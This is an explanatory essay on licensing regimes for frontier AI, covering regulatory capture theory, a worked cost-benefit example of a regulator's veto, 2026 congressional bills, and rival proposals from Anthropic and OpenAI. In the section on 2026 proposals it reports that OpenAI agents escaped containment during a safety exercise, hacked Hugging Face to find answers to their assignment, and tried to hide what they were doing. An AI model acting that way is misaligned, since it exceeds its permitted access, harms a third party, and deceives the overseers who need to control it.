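# Regulatory capture and public backlash in licensing regimes for frontier AI

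## What a licence for frontier AI would be, and what capture, delay and backlash mean

A licensing regime for frontier AI is a law that forbids companies to train, release or operate the most capable AI models without government permission. Before releasing a finished model, a company would have to send its test results to a regulator and wait for officials to approve the release, ask for more tests or refuse. As of December 2026, Congress has several rival proposals for governing such models before it. Much of the dispute over licensing is about whether the companies would come to control this wait, how long it would last, and how the public would react if it went wrong.

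Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the few companies that build them. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary the next. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists four usual features of these models: they serve many purposes, cost a great deal to develop, can be used for harm as well as good, and pose risks to society as well as to individual users. The FDA is the Food and Drug Administration, which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States. Advocates of an AI licence most often cite it as the example to follow.

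### What a government could license

A government could license the developer, much as it charters a bank. A company that showed it had adequate security, staff and procedures could then build models for as long as it kept to the licence's conditions. The government could instead license each large training run, the long computation that produces a model. No finished model exists to test at that point, so the decision would have to rest on other things, such as the amount of computing power and the security of the data centre. It could also license each release, when examiners can test the model. Or it could license independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess developers' safety measures.

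The choice of which stage to license matters because risks arise at different moments. Smith (2024) argues in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that a release licence alone would leave a gap, because a rival state could steal a powerful model from a badly defended data centre before anyone had applied to release it. In his example of a fuller scheme, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and then another to offer it to customers. A simpler law could require one licence at the outset, with conditions that apply throughout, or license only the release and require the company to explain at that stage how it had trained the model. The release decision is especially important for open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run or alter them, because a regulator who regrets the decision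 has no practical way to recall the copies.

Several milder instruments do not require a company to get permission. Registration lets the government know that a company or a model exists. Disclosure requires the company to report or publish information. President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers of certain large models to report test results, but did not make release depend on those results. An audit adds an outsider's judgement to the company's own. Liability lets injured people sue after the harm has happened, which supporters of licensing consider too late if the harm is grave enough. These instruments can work alongside a licence, as they do in medicine, and Carpenter and Ezell warn against treating the case for one as a case against another.

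People use these terms loosely. Smith describes licensing as a system in which developers register with a government body that then requires certain practices of them, which could also describe registration with added rules. A proposal can be usefully classed as licensing or registration by whether an official could lawfully refuse a developer permission.

### Approval regulation

Some licences require little more than a form and a fee, but the kind most people have in mind for AI is approval regulation. As Carpenter and Ezell define it, the regulator requires a company to test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and then uses the results to decide whether the company may take that step. If the regulator can't refuse permission, the testing requirement is only a form of disclosure. Refusing permission without requiring tests creates an entry barrier, a cost or rule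 that established firms bear more easily than newcomers.

Medicines show how the two powers support each other. A company tests a new drug on animals, then on a small number of people for basic toxicity, then on patients for safety and effect, and submits all the results to the agency. The agency can dictate how the company runs the trials because the company needs its approval. The company also tests more than it otherwise would, since the agency is likely to demand stronger evidence than the company would demand of itself. Most of the expense is in the trials, so a faster agency decision would remove only part of the burden. Drug companies earn most from their newest products and will need to apply again, which gives them a reason to keep the agency's good opinion. After approval, the agency can still demand new warnings, order further studies or take the drug off the market.

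Approval regulation presupposes that the regulator can identify the product and measure its risks, which is doubtful for AI. This also makes it different from the licences that American airlines and truckers once needed, called certificates of "convenience and necessity", which depended largely on whether officials thought the market needed another carrier. The history of those certificates is good evidence of how incumbents use a veto, but weaker evidence of what happens when the veto depends on a safety test.

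### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from the regulated industry's influence on policymakers. Wei, Ezell and colleagues require both conditions in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, so lobbying that produces a good rule is not capture, and neither is a bad rule that officials wrote without the industry's help. Some influence is desirable, since the companies know things about their models that the government does not.

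Both halves are hard to prove. The 17 specialists whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so "the public interest" is itself in dispute. Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, an online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, suggests asking whether special interests have bent policy away from the purposes that Congress has written into law. That test suits an agency that drifts from its statute, but it is much less useful when the complaint is that companies shaped the statute, which is the stage that American AI legislation has reached. The cause is hard to prove because the definition that Carpenter and the historian David Moss use, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires a diversion of policy "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Showing that a company gained from a rule is therefore only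 a first step towards proving capture.

Capture also varies in degree. Moss and Carpenter call it strong when regulation does the public net harm, and weak when regulation still does good but less than it could. They suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. If they are right, evidence that industry influenced an AI licence would not by itself show that the public would be better off without the licence.

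Regulatory capture can make rules too heavy for newcomers or too weak to protect the public. A licence would be too heavy, for example, if it required tests so expensive that only three companies could afford them, and too weak if those companies persuaded the regulator to adopt tests that no model ever failed. According to Wei and colleagues, most commentators on AI have only the heavy form in mind, although scholars of regulation now study both. The distinction matters in practice because the obvious remedies are opposite, loosening the rules in the first case and tightening them in the second. A single licence could also have both faults if it were expensive to obtain but required little on safety.

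An entry barrier can also arise without anyone planning it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving to the FDA that a drug is safe and effective costs money, which large firms can find more easily than small innovators. The bank-safety rules that Congress passed in 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. Both sets of rules had a public purpose and may on balance have served it.

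### Why an industry might want a licence

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is the classic account of the heavy form. American refiners had obtained quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Stigler asked why the refiners did not seek the cash instead, and answered that they would have had to share it with every new refinery that opened. A limit on entry or supply keeps the gain among existing firms. He concluded that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and a licence does this very effectively because practising without one is a crime.

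A democracy would agree to such a rule because the gains go to a few firms, each with a great deal at stake, while the costs fall on millions of people, each of whom loses too little to look into it. A legislator who turns the industry down makes a determined opponent and gets little thanks from the public. The industry can also offer the votes and resources that a party needs. Stigler conjectured that the more concentrated an industry is, the more it can spend on getting its way. Frontier AI has only a handful of companies, so it fits that description well.

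Stigler also expected licensing to come late or not at all where it hurt a group able to organise, which people who apply his theory to AI tend to leave out. He found that occupations whose members work mainly for businesses were less likely to have licences, since employers have reason to resist them. Frontier developers sell to large businesses and compete with developers of open-weight models, who also have good reason to object. His theory therefore implies that the leading companies would like an entry barrier but would not necessarily get one.

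Stigler's evidence was thin. In the early 1930s, states where railways hauled freight over shorter distances, and so competed more directly with trucks, set lower weight limits for trucks. He attributed this to the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, relay an explanation that doesn't involve such influence: thinly populated states have longer hauls and also less to fear from heavy trucks. Stigler called the results of his second test, on when states began to license 11 occupations, "not robust". Within about a decade of his article, the federal government had also deregulated airlines and trucking, which a theory of entry barriers had not led anyone to expect.

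The political scientist Marver Bernstein had earlier placed the danger at a different time. His *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) describes the life cycle of a regulatory agency. Reformers campaign for a new agency and usually win one with a vague mandate. In its youth the agency is aggressive and has the public's attention. Then that attention fades, the staff settle into routine, and the commissioners find that they need the industry's support to defend their budget. In old age the agency mostly protects the status quo, with a backlog of work and too few people to clear it.

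The story is plausible, but Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, objected that it does not explain why an industry strong enough to capture an agency could not have prevented its creation, or why the industry's customers would not capture the agency instead. It also does not fit the history of America's first major regulatory commission. The railways supported the original Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, and later amendments were less favourable to them, which is the reverse of the sequence Bernstein describes. Weingast (1978) adds that decline need not be permanent, because a captured agency can recover when voters start to care about its subject again. Someone worried about capture of an AI licence would, on Stigler's theory, look at who is drafting the bill and, on Bernstein's, at who will still be watching the agency ten years after the bill passes.

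Bruce Yandle explained how self-interest and sincere conviction can lead different groups to support the same law. As a government economist in the 1970s, he reviewed costly regulations and was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose them and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. His 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* compares such cases to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell illegal alcohol, support them because they close legal competitors for a day. Applied to AI, the Baptists would be people who fear catastrophic accidents, and the bootleggers would be any established company that expected a licence to keep rivals out. The comparison explains how a licensing law might pass, but it doesn't settle whether the law would be good, since the fear of accidents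 may be justified.

### Delay and confusion without capture

A licensing agency can fail the public even without industry influence. It may be slow because the law requires hearings and reviews, because it cannot hire enough people who understand the models, or because officials have more to fear from approving a dangerous product than from delaying a useful one. Yandle argued that regulators try to minimise, among other things, the harm they would suffer from making a mistake. Posner observed that some legislatures give agencies tasks for which no adequate method of measurement exists, and Smith, who favours licensing, concedes that the science of testing AI models is at an early stage.

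A licensing regime can be confusing without being slow. A regulator could decide every application within a week and still leave companies unable to tell whether the law covers their model or what evidence the regulator would accept.

Stigler treated delay as a burden of regulation that an industry would hardly choose. He cited a finding that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state, because of the administrative costs of federal review, including delay. Yet a large company can survive a six-month wait that would bankrupt a small one, so slow and obscure rules may still favour incumbents. An observer who saw only the result could easily mistake this for capture. More staff and clearer rules would help with delay but would do little about an agency that served the companies on purpose.

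### Backlash against whom

Backlash here means a broad turn of public opinion against the technology, the companies or the regulator. Suppose a licensed model contributes to a serious accident. Some people may conclude that the technology is too dangerous, refuse to use it and call for a ban. Others may keep using AI but blame the companies and want damages, break-ups or stricter rules. Still others may blame the regulator who approved the model and ask for a tougher agency or no agency at all.

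A poll that records "anger about AI" without separating these groups is a poor guide to what voters would accept, because anger at the companies can strengthen the case for a licence while anger at the regulator can destroy it. The regulator also faces a risk that the companies don't, which is that people will expect too much of it. American Heritage's *The Regulatory Agencies* attributes part of the apparent failure of American commissions to sponsors who expected too much of them. A licence invites similar expectations, because many people will take an approval as the government's word that a model is safe.

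### Four views of a licence

Supporters of licensing argue that some harms from frontier models would be too large to repair, so somebody outside the company must be able to stop a release. Free-market critics expect the leading companies to turn that power against newcomers. Critics of corporate lobbying fear that the same companies' influence will lead to no licensing requirement at all, or to one they can hardly fail to meet. A fourth group doubts that even an honest and independent agency could define the product, measure its risks and decide before the next model arrives.

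They disagree about what the leading companies want from government, whether any tests are good enough to justify a veto, and whether a dangerous release or a needless refusal is easier to undo. The prospect of backlash doesn't settle the matter for any of them, because an accident with an unlicensed model could turn people against the technology, and a licence that failed to prevent an accident could turn them against the regulator as well.

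## The case for licensing frontier AI

Supporters of licensing start with harms that no lawsuit could remedy. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) opens with a medicine that the American company S.E. Massengill began selling in 1937, mainly for children with strep throat. The company's laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance but not the toxicity, and the liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people had died by the time the FDA retrieved the remaining stock. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it.

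Salvador compared American AI in 2024 to medicine just before that disaster, because developers still decided for themselves what to test. The comparison may understate the problem, since inspectors could collect the unsold bottles but could not collect the copies of a published or stolen model.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, give three reasons to act early. A model can turn out to have dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect and may not detect. Once many people can use the model, the developer can't reliably prevent misuse. The model's abilities can also spread quickly to people who ignore the original safeguards. The harms they describe include a non-expert making a biological weapon, a catastrophic cyberattack and a model that evades human control. They did not think the models of 2023 posed such severe risks, but they argued that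 regulators should assume the next generation might, since developers could not reliably predict which model would.

The developer also has too little reason to prevent these harms, because it keeps the profits from a release while other people bear most of the risk. The threat of damages only partly corrects this, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth, however large the loss it causes.

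Competition further discourages caution. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, despite what it called a "real competitive cost". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Dario Amodei, chief executive of its rival Anthropic, argues that voluntary promises can't solve this. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarizes him as saying that a single company backing out of its commitments is enough to put the public at risk. Both companies have an interest in rules that bind their rivals, but the problem they describe exists whether or not they raise it.

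### When a veto pays

A duty to test would not be enough if the company could ignore the result. The following example, which uses invented numbers, shows why supporters also want a power to refuse.

| Assumption (invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that a new model is dangerous | 1 in 100 |
| Harm to the public if a company releases a dangerous model | $1,000 billion |
| Share of dangerous models that the tests catch | 60 percent |
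| Share of safe models that wrongly fail the tests | 10 percent |
| Cost to the public of a three-month wait for the tests | $2 billion |
| Cost to the public of holding back a safe model for a further year | $8 billion |
| Cost to the company of the same two delays | $5 billion and $20 billion |
| Most that the company could pay in damages | $200 billion |

The company loses more from a delay than the public does because some of its customers go to rivals, who gain what it loses.

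Suppose that companies build 1,000 such models over the years, of which ten are dangerous. Without a regulator, the ten cause $10,000 billion of harm. With a regulator that can refuse a release, tests stop six of them and prevent $6,000 billion of that harm. But the regulator also delays every model by three months, which costs $2,000 billion in all, and wrongly fails 99 safe ones, which costs about $800 billion more. The net benefit to the public is roughly $3,200 billion, or $3.2 billion per model.

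The company, however, has no financial reason to run the tests, which would cost it $5 billion in lost sales. Even if it acted on the results, it would reduce its chance of having to pay $200 billion by only 0.6 percentage points, saving it $1.2 billion on average.

Suppose next that the law requires the tests but lets the company decide whether to release the model. Of the 105 models that fail, six are dangerous, so releasing a failed model does $57 billion of expected harm to the public, while holding it back for a year costs the public less than $8 billion. But the company expects to lose about $11 billion in damages if it releases the model and $20 billion in sales if it waits, so it releases the model. A regulator with the power to refuse a license would prevent this. Compulsory insurance against the whole loss might too, if any insurer would sell it.

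A veto does more good than harm when p × s × H is greater than w + (1 − p) × f × d. Here p is the chance that a model is dangerous, s is the share of dangerous models that the tests catch, and H is the harm a dangerous model would do. The loss to the public from waiting for the tests is w, the share of safe models that fail them is f, and the loss from holding back a safe model is d.

The answer is sensitive to these numbers. The veto would do more harm than good if the tests caught only a quarter of dangerous models, if they took a year instead of three months, if only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, or if the worst accident cost $100 billion, which the company could pay. The case for a licence therefore depends on very large harms and reasonably good tests. Nobody knows p or s for frontier AI with any confidence, and much of the disagreement about licensing comes from different guesses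 about them.

The example also shows why a useful regulator might be unpopular. Of the 105 models it held back, 99 were safe. The developers and customers of those models would have good reason to complain, and nobody would see the six disasters the regulator prevented.

### From the Senate hearing to a certification scheme

The idea reached a wide audience in May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. At a Senate hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the industry's best-known critics, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before a model went into wide use. Salvador lists both men as public supporters of approval regulation, along with Amodei. Their agreement made licensing look like common ground, but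 Altman's proposal also made people suspicious because his future competitors would have to satisfy the rule he was asking for.

In their July paper, Anderljung and colleagues called for a process for setting safety standards, a requirement that developers register and report, and a way to make them comply. For enforcement, they considered a supervisory authority that could penalise violations, or a licence requirement for releasing models and perhaps also for developing them. They admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute. Two of the paper's first six authors worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind, although the paper did not represent their employers' views.

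In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. Congress did not enact it. When Salvador wrote a year later, the only federal rules specific to frontier models were the reporting requirements in President Biden's executive order, and no existing model was large enough to trigger them.

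Salvador described in detail how approval might work, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A company planning to train a model using computing power above a high threshold would first apply for permission. It would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities would develop, and show that it had the agreed safety and security measures in place.

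The regulator would then monitor the training and, during it, draw up requirements for release. For each requirement, the company would propose an experiment to show that the model met it. After training, the company would have to run the experiments and satisfy the regulator that the results met the requirements. An approved model would receive a "deployment card", which would set the conditions for its use and the safety measures that had to continue after release.

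This arrangement addresses one complaint about licensing, because a company would know what it had to prove before it finished the product. The regulator's staff would also work closely with the company for a long time while they agreed on how to test the model. That contact could lead to better tests, but it could also lead to tests that favor the applicant.

Salvador supports the choice of model by citing the safety record of American commercial aviation, which had seen only two deaths since 2010. A collision over Washington in January 2025 has since killed 67 people, and the figure also omits the two crashes abroad of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. Flying is still very safe, but the comparison is weak for a more basic reason. Engineers know a good deal about why aircraft fail, while regulators, as Salvador concedes, do not yet have a complete list of requirements for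 a safe AI model or reliable experiments to test them. Better testing was among the report's most urgent recommendations. Salvador also warned that a company might use an unapproved model internally, which the regulator would find hard to detect.

### Permission under the proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped containment during a safety exercise. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. A law that applied only to public releases would not have covered an exercise inside a company. The most ambitious proposals since then also cover model development.

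Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would go furthest. On 3 September they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders's office described as "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They introduced it on 23 September, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

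The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that surpasses human cognitive performance in most domains or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would create a licensing regime for less capable systems. Any company that built or sold a system trained with 10^25 or more computing operations would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The company would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

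The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, alter it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation and forfeit assets. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

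The bill would also halt all work on advanced systems until the department was fully staffed and had made its rules. This would give the industry a reason to want a working regulator quickly. But a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it early by filling them with people who would approve everything. A long pause would suit companies that already had an advanced model to sell, since nobody could lawfully build a better one.

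Much would depend on how officials decided which systems the ban covered. The sponsors' first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some people would say describes models already on sale. The bill they introduced has a narrower definition, but it would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide what they were doing, so a strict official could conclude that the ban already covered models of that kind.

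The threshold for needing a charter raises a similar question. S. 2938, a separate Senate bill, sets its threshold for advanced systems at 10^26 operations, ten times the charter threshold, according to the bill tracker CongressDocket. A lower threshold would cover more of the dangerous models but also more small companies. As computing gets cheaper, any fixed number will also cover more developers each year. S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy propose another definition, but Congress would have to approve it. Requiring approval would make it harder for a company to get the definition changed quietly, but also for the government to correct it quickly.

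The Sanders-Casar bill has some support inside the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed it. A company's staff may disagree with its lobbyists. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors but asked for a "more measured approach".

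The bill was still in committee in early November, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors said in September that it should be a top priority if Democrats won back Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats have since won both chambers, but President Trump opposes such controls and could veto a new version.

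Other proposals would divide the power differently. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has proposed a framework based on charters, and a Senate draft includes a power to block models. Anthropic's draft bill would require a court order to halt a model.

The requirement for a court order affects whether a model stays in use during a dispute. A company that an American agency turns down can usually ask a federal court to review the decision, even if the law that created the agency doesn't mention appeals, but the model stays off the market while the case continues. If the government has to persuade a judge first, the model stays in use until the judge rules. This reduces the damage a mistaken official can do, but it may increase the damage from a dangerous model.

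### What Amodei and Altman proposed on 30 November

Amodei's latest proposal, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), would give officials more power to stop a model. He rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He thinks companies should still slow down enough to proceed safely, and sets out five principles for a law.

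Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the regulatory principles that Anthropic's CEO proposed. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks when they began training a new model, began using it internally or released it, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or government-licensed private bodies would test the models and audit the companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its training, internal use or release under clear procedures. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as its employees.

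The other two principles concern speed. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the authorities could extend the wait. The purpose is to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which models design ever better models without human involvement.

The authorities could also hold back a model whose safety measures had not kept up with its abilities. Instead of this, Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies could use for AI research. ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) reports that he preferred to tie restrictions to safety because this would reward a company for making its models safer and not simply slow it down.

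A power to block comes close to a licence, because an official could lawfully refuse permission, but the two differ when the regulator does not act. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a company could not proceed until the department approved. Under a power to block, a company that had met the testing requirements could proceed unless the authorities stopped it. If the regulator had too few staff, the first rule would leave safe models waiting and the second would let dangerous ones through. In the worked example above, a dangerous release does 125 times as much harm as wrongly delaying a model for a year, which favours the first rule, provided that the tests are good enough and dangerous models are common enough.

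Anthropic has begun to apply weaker versions of some of these rules to itself. It has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants in law. This gap is what we would expect if he is right that a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, but it could also be a sign of bad faith.

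OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published the same day by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposes a more modest role for government. It calls for shared standards for all developers. Developers would accept limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, and could raise those limits as safety methods improved. They would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

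The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity reflects what a model can do more closely than a count of computing operations does, but it is easier to manipulate because the score depends on the text chosen for the test. A regulator who relied on it would need to choose the text and keep it secret. In 2023 Altman asked for an agency that could withdraw a company's licence, so standards agreed among developers would be a smaller step unless a law made them binding.

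### How supporters answer the charge of capture

Anderljung and colleagues warn that their own proposal risks regulatory capture and that badly balanced rules could hold back innovation. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework called for strict conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff. Salvador recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, research into reducing the cost of approval, and security rules to stop a company's secrets from reaching its competitors through the regulator.

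Others would combine a licence with competition policy, public funding or liability. Competition authorities could stop licensed companies from buying their rivals or tying up the supply of chips. Public money could pay for a small developer's tests, which would remove part of the entry barrier. Liability would give a company a reason to be careful even after a lenient regulator had approved its model.

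The Sanders-Casar bill relies on scientific advisers and severe penalties. The advisers could help the department question what companies tell it, although many of the people who best understand frontier models work for those companies or hope to. The penalties deter companies from breaking the rules, but they don't prevent companies from influencing those rules.

Amodei's principles include more safeguards that would still work if the regulator became too friendly with the companies it oversees. Embedded evaluators and public reports of serious incidents would give outsiders some way to notice the problem. In many areas, states could set stricter rules than the federal government, and a company that had obeyed every rule would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. These last two provisions are some evidence that the proposal isn't an attempt to keep competitors out, since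 a company that wanted a law mainly for its own protection would probably ask for it to preempt state laws and block lawsuits.

Anthropic could nevertheless bear the cost of such a law more easily than most companies. It went public on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei published his principles, and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A new company would be exempt while its models were well behind the frontier, but it would face the full cost of evaluators, audits and waiting periods just as it began to compete with Anthropic. If several states added their own rules, it would have to comply with those too.

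## The case that licences protect the leading companies

Other leading companies could also afford the rules Anthropic is asking for. By July 2026, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI, all within five weeks. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, all three wanted independent testing before release and a body that could limit access to the most dangerous models. Their companies already have the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that certification would require. Axios expected start-ups and open-source developers to face "a much steeper climb".

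Licences would protect the leading companies even if everyone warning of the dangers, including Amodei, is sincere. A licence that costs each applicant about the same burdens a small company far more than a large one, so the leaders face fewer competitors and can charge more. As Stigler argued about entry limits in general, newcomers can't share in the gain. If the tests also prevent few accidents, the public pays monopoly prices and gets little safety in return.

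### Who makes the charge

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued that licences would protect the leading companies in June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* applied Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists to AI and warned of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and now runs a fund for AI start-ups, said some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source".

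David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser, has since become the most prominent critic. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him in October 2025 accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks told them to slow down without waiting for the government. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that if they didn't, people would know their call was "another bid for regulatory capture".

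In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez, the Canadian developer's chief executive, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". He doesn't oppose regulation. According to Karadeglia and Lord (2026) in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, he thinks the risks are real and the public and governments should find the solutions, in consultation with industry.

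Most of these critics have money at stake too. Andreessen and Sacks invest in start-ups, and in 2023 LeCun's employer was giving away its models. Cohere sells models that customers run on their own premises and has released some openly, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). A rule that favoured closed models would therefore hurt its business.

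Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, told a conference in September that he didn't want "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy" and that he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His criticism is harder to attribute to self-interest, because a barrier to Anthropic's competitors should raise the value of that investment. However, his firm also backs other technology companies.

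### How a licence could favour large companies

The simplest way a licence can protect leading companies is by imposing a fixed cost. A company has to interpret the law, document its procedures and pay an assessor whether it has ten customers or ten million. The figures below are invented.

| Invented figures | Large laboratory | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 billion | $50 million |
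| Annual cost of compliance | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.02 percent | 20 percent |
| Cash in the bank | $30 billion | $90 million |
| Monthly spending beyond revenue | $1 billion | $10 million |

As a share of revenue, the same bill is a thousand times larger for the start-up. Before the licence, the start-up had enough cash for nine months, and paying for compliance uses up one of them. If it then has to wait six months for an assessor, it has two months left to sell its product or find new investors. The large laboratory still has about two years of cash after the same wait, and its older models continue to earn money while it waits.

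Waiting for approval could hurt small developers more than fees would. Sacks calls the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the American driving licence offices known for long waits. A private system could have queues too. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter article published under the pseudonym Amuse on X, points out that a rich company can keep a scarce assessor on retainer while a laboratory of 12 engineers can't. The bill's sponsors anticipated some of this, and would have Congress's auditors check every year whether the assessor market has enough capacity and what barriers new assessors face.

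Officials might also write standards around what the leaders already do. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which several of them were already producing voluntarily. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column in Hot Air, quotes Amodei's hope that Anthropic's experience will "help to demonstrate to lawmakers how safety-based pacing might work in practice". Lawmakers have good reason to learn from companies' experience, but a rival with a different and equally safe method might then have to explain why it departs from the usual one, or rebuild its procedures to match.

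Gomez fears that the group of approved assessors could become fixed in the same way. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three firms as official suppliers of credit ratings and published no criteria for others to qualify. He writes that there were still three twenty-five years later. The commission recognised several more firms in the 1980s and early 1990s, but mergers brought the number back down. His precedent is therefore better evidence that such a market stays concentrated than that new firms cannot enter it.

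Finally, the regulator would depend on the companies' people and equipment. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, describes a "tokenocracy", in which only people with access to enough computing power can do the research needed to hold the laboratories to account (reported in Broadband Breakfast, *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, 2026). The regulator would borrow engineers from the leading laboratories or hire their former staff. Even if these staff were honest, they could find familiar designs easier to approve.

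### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight developers could face licence conditions that they can't meet however much they spend. A regulator may order a company to withdraw a model, watch for misuse or add a safeguard after release. OpenAI can do this on its own servers, but an open-weight developer can't control the copies it has published. A licence that required developers to be able to withdraw a model would in effect ban them from publishing the weights of any model it covered. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, told the same panel as Frazier that "no one knows how to deal with distributed open weight models".

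Open-weight models also put pressure on the leading companies' prices. Hot Air reports that Chinese open-weight models cost as little as one-thirtieth as much to run as American ones. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* raises the possibility that open models are "the real target" of Amodei's proposals. It adds that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM, an open Chinese model, to analyse the attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's models hindered the work. Restricting open models can therefore weaken defenders as well as attackers.

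The rule isn't necessarily a pretext, however, just because an open-weight developer can't comply with it. Developers can't recall a dangerous model once they've published its weights, and that risk would justify a stricter test before publication even if Anthropic and OpenAI didn't exist. The objection is much stronger against a rule that treats all open models alike than against one that covers only those with dangerous abilities.

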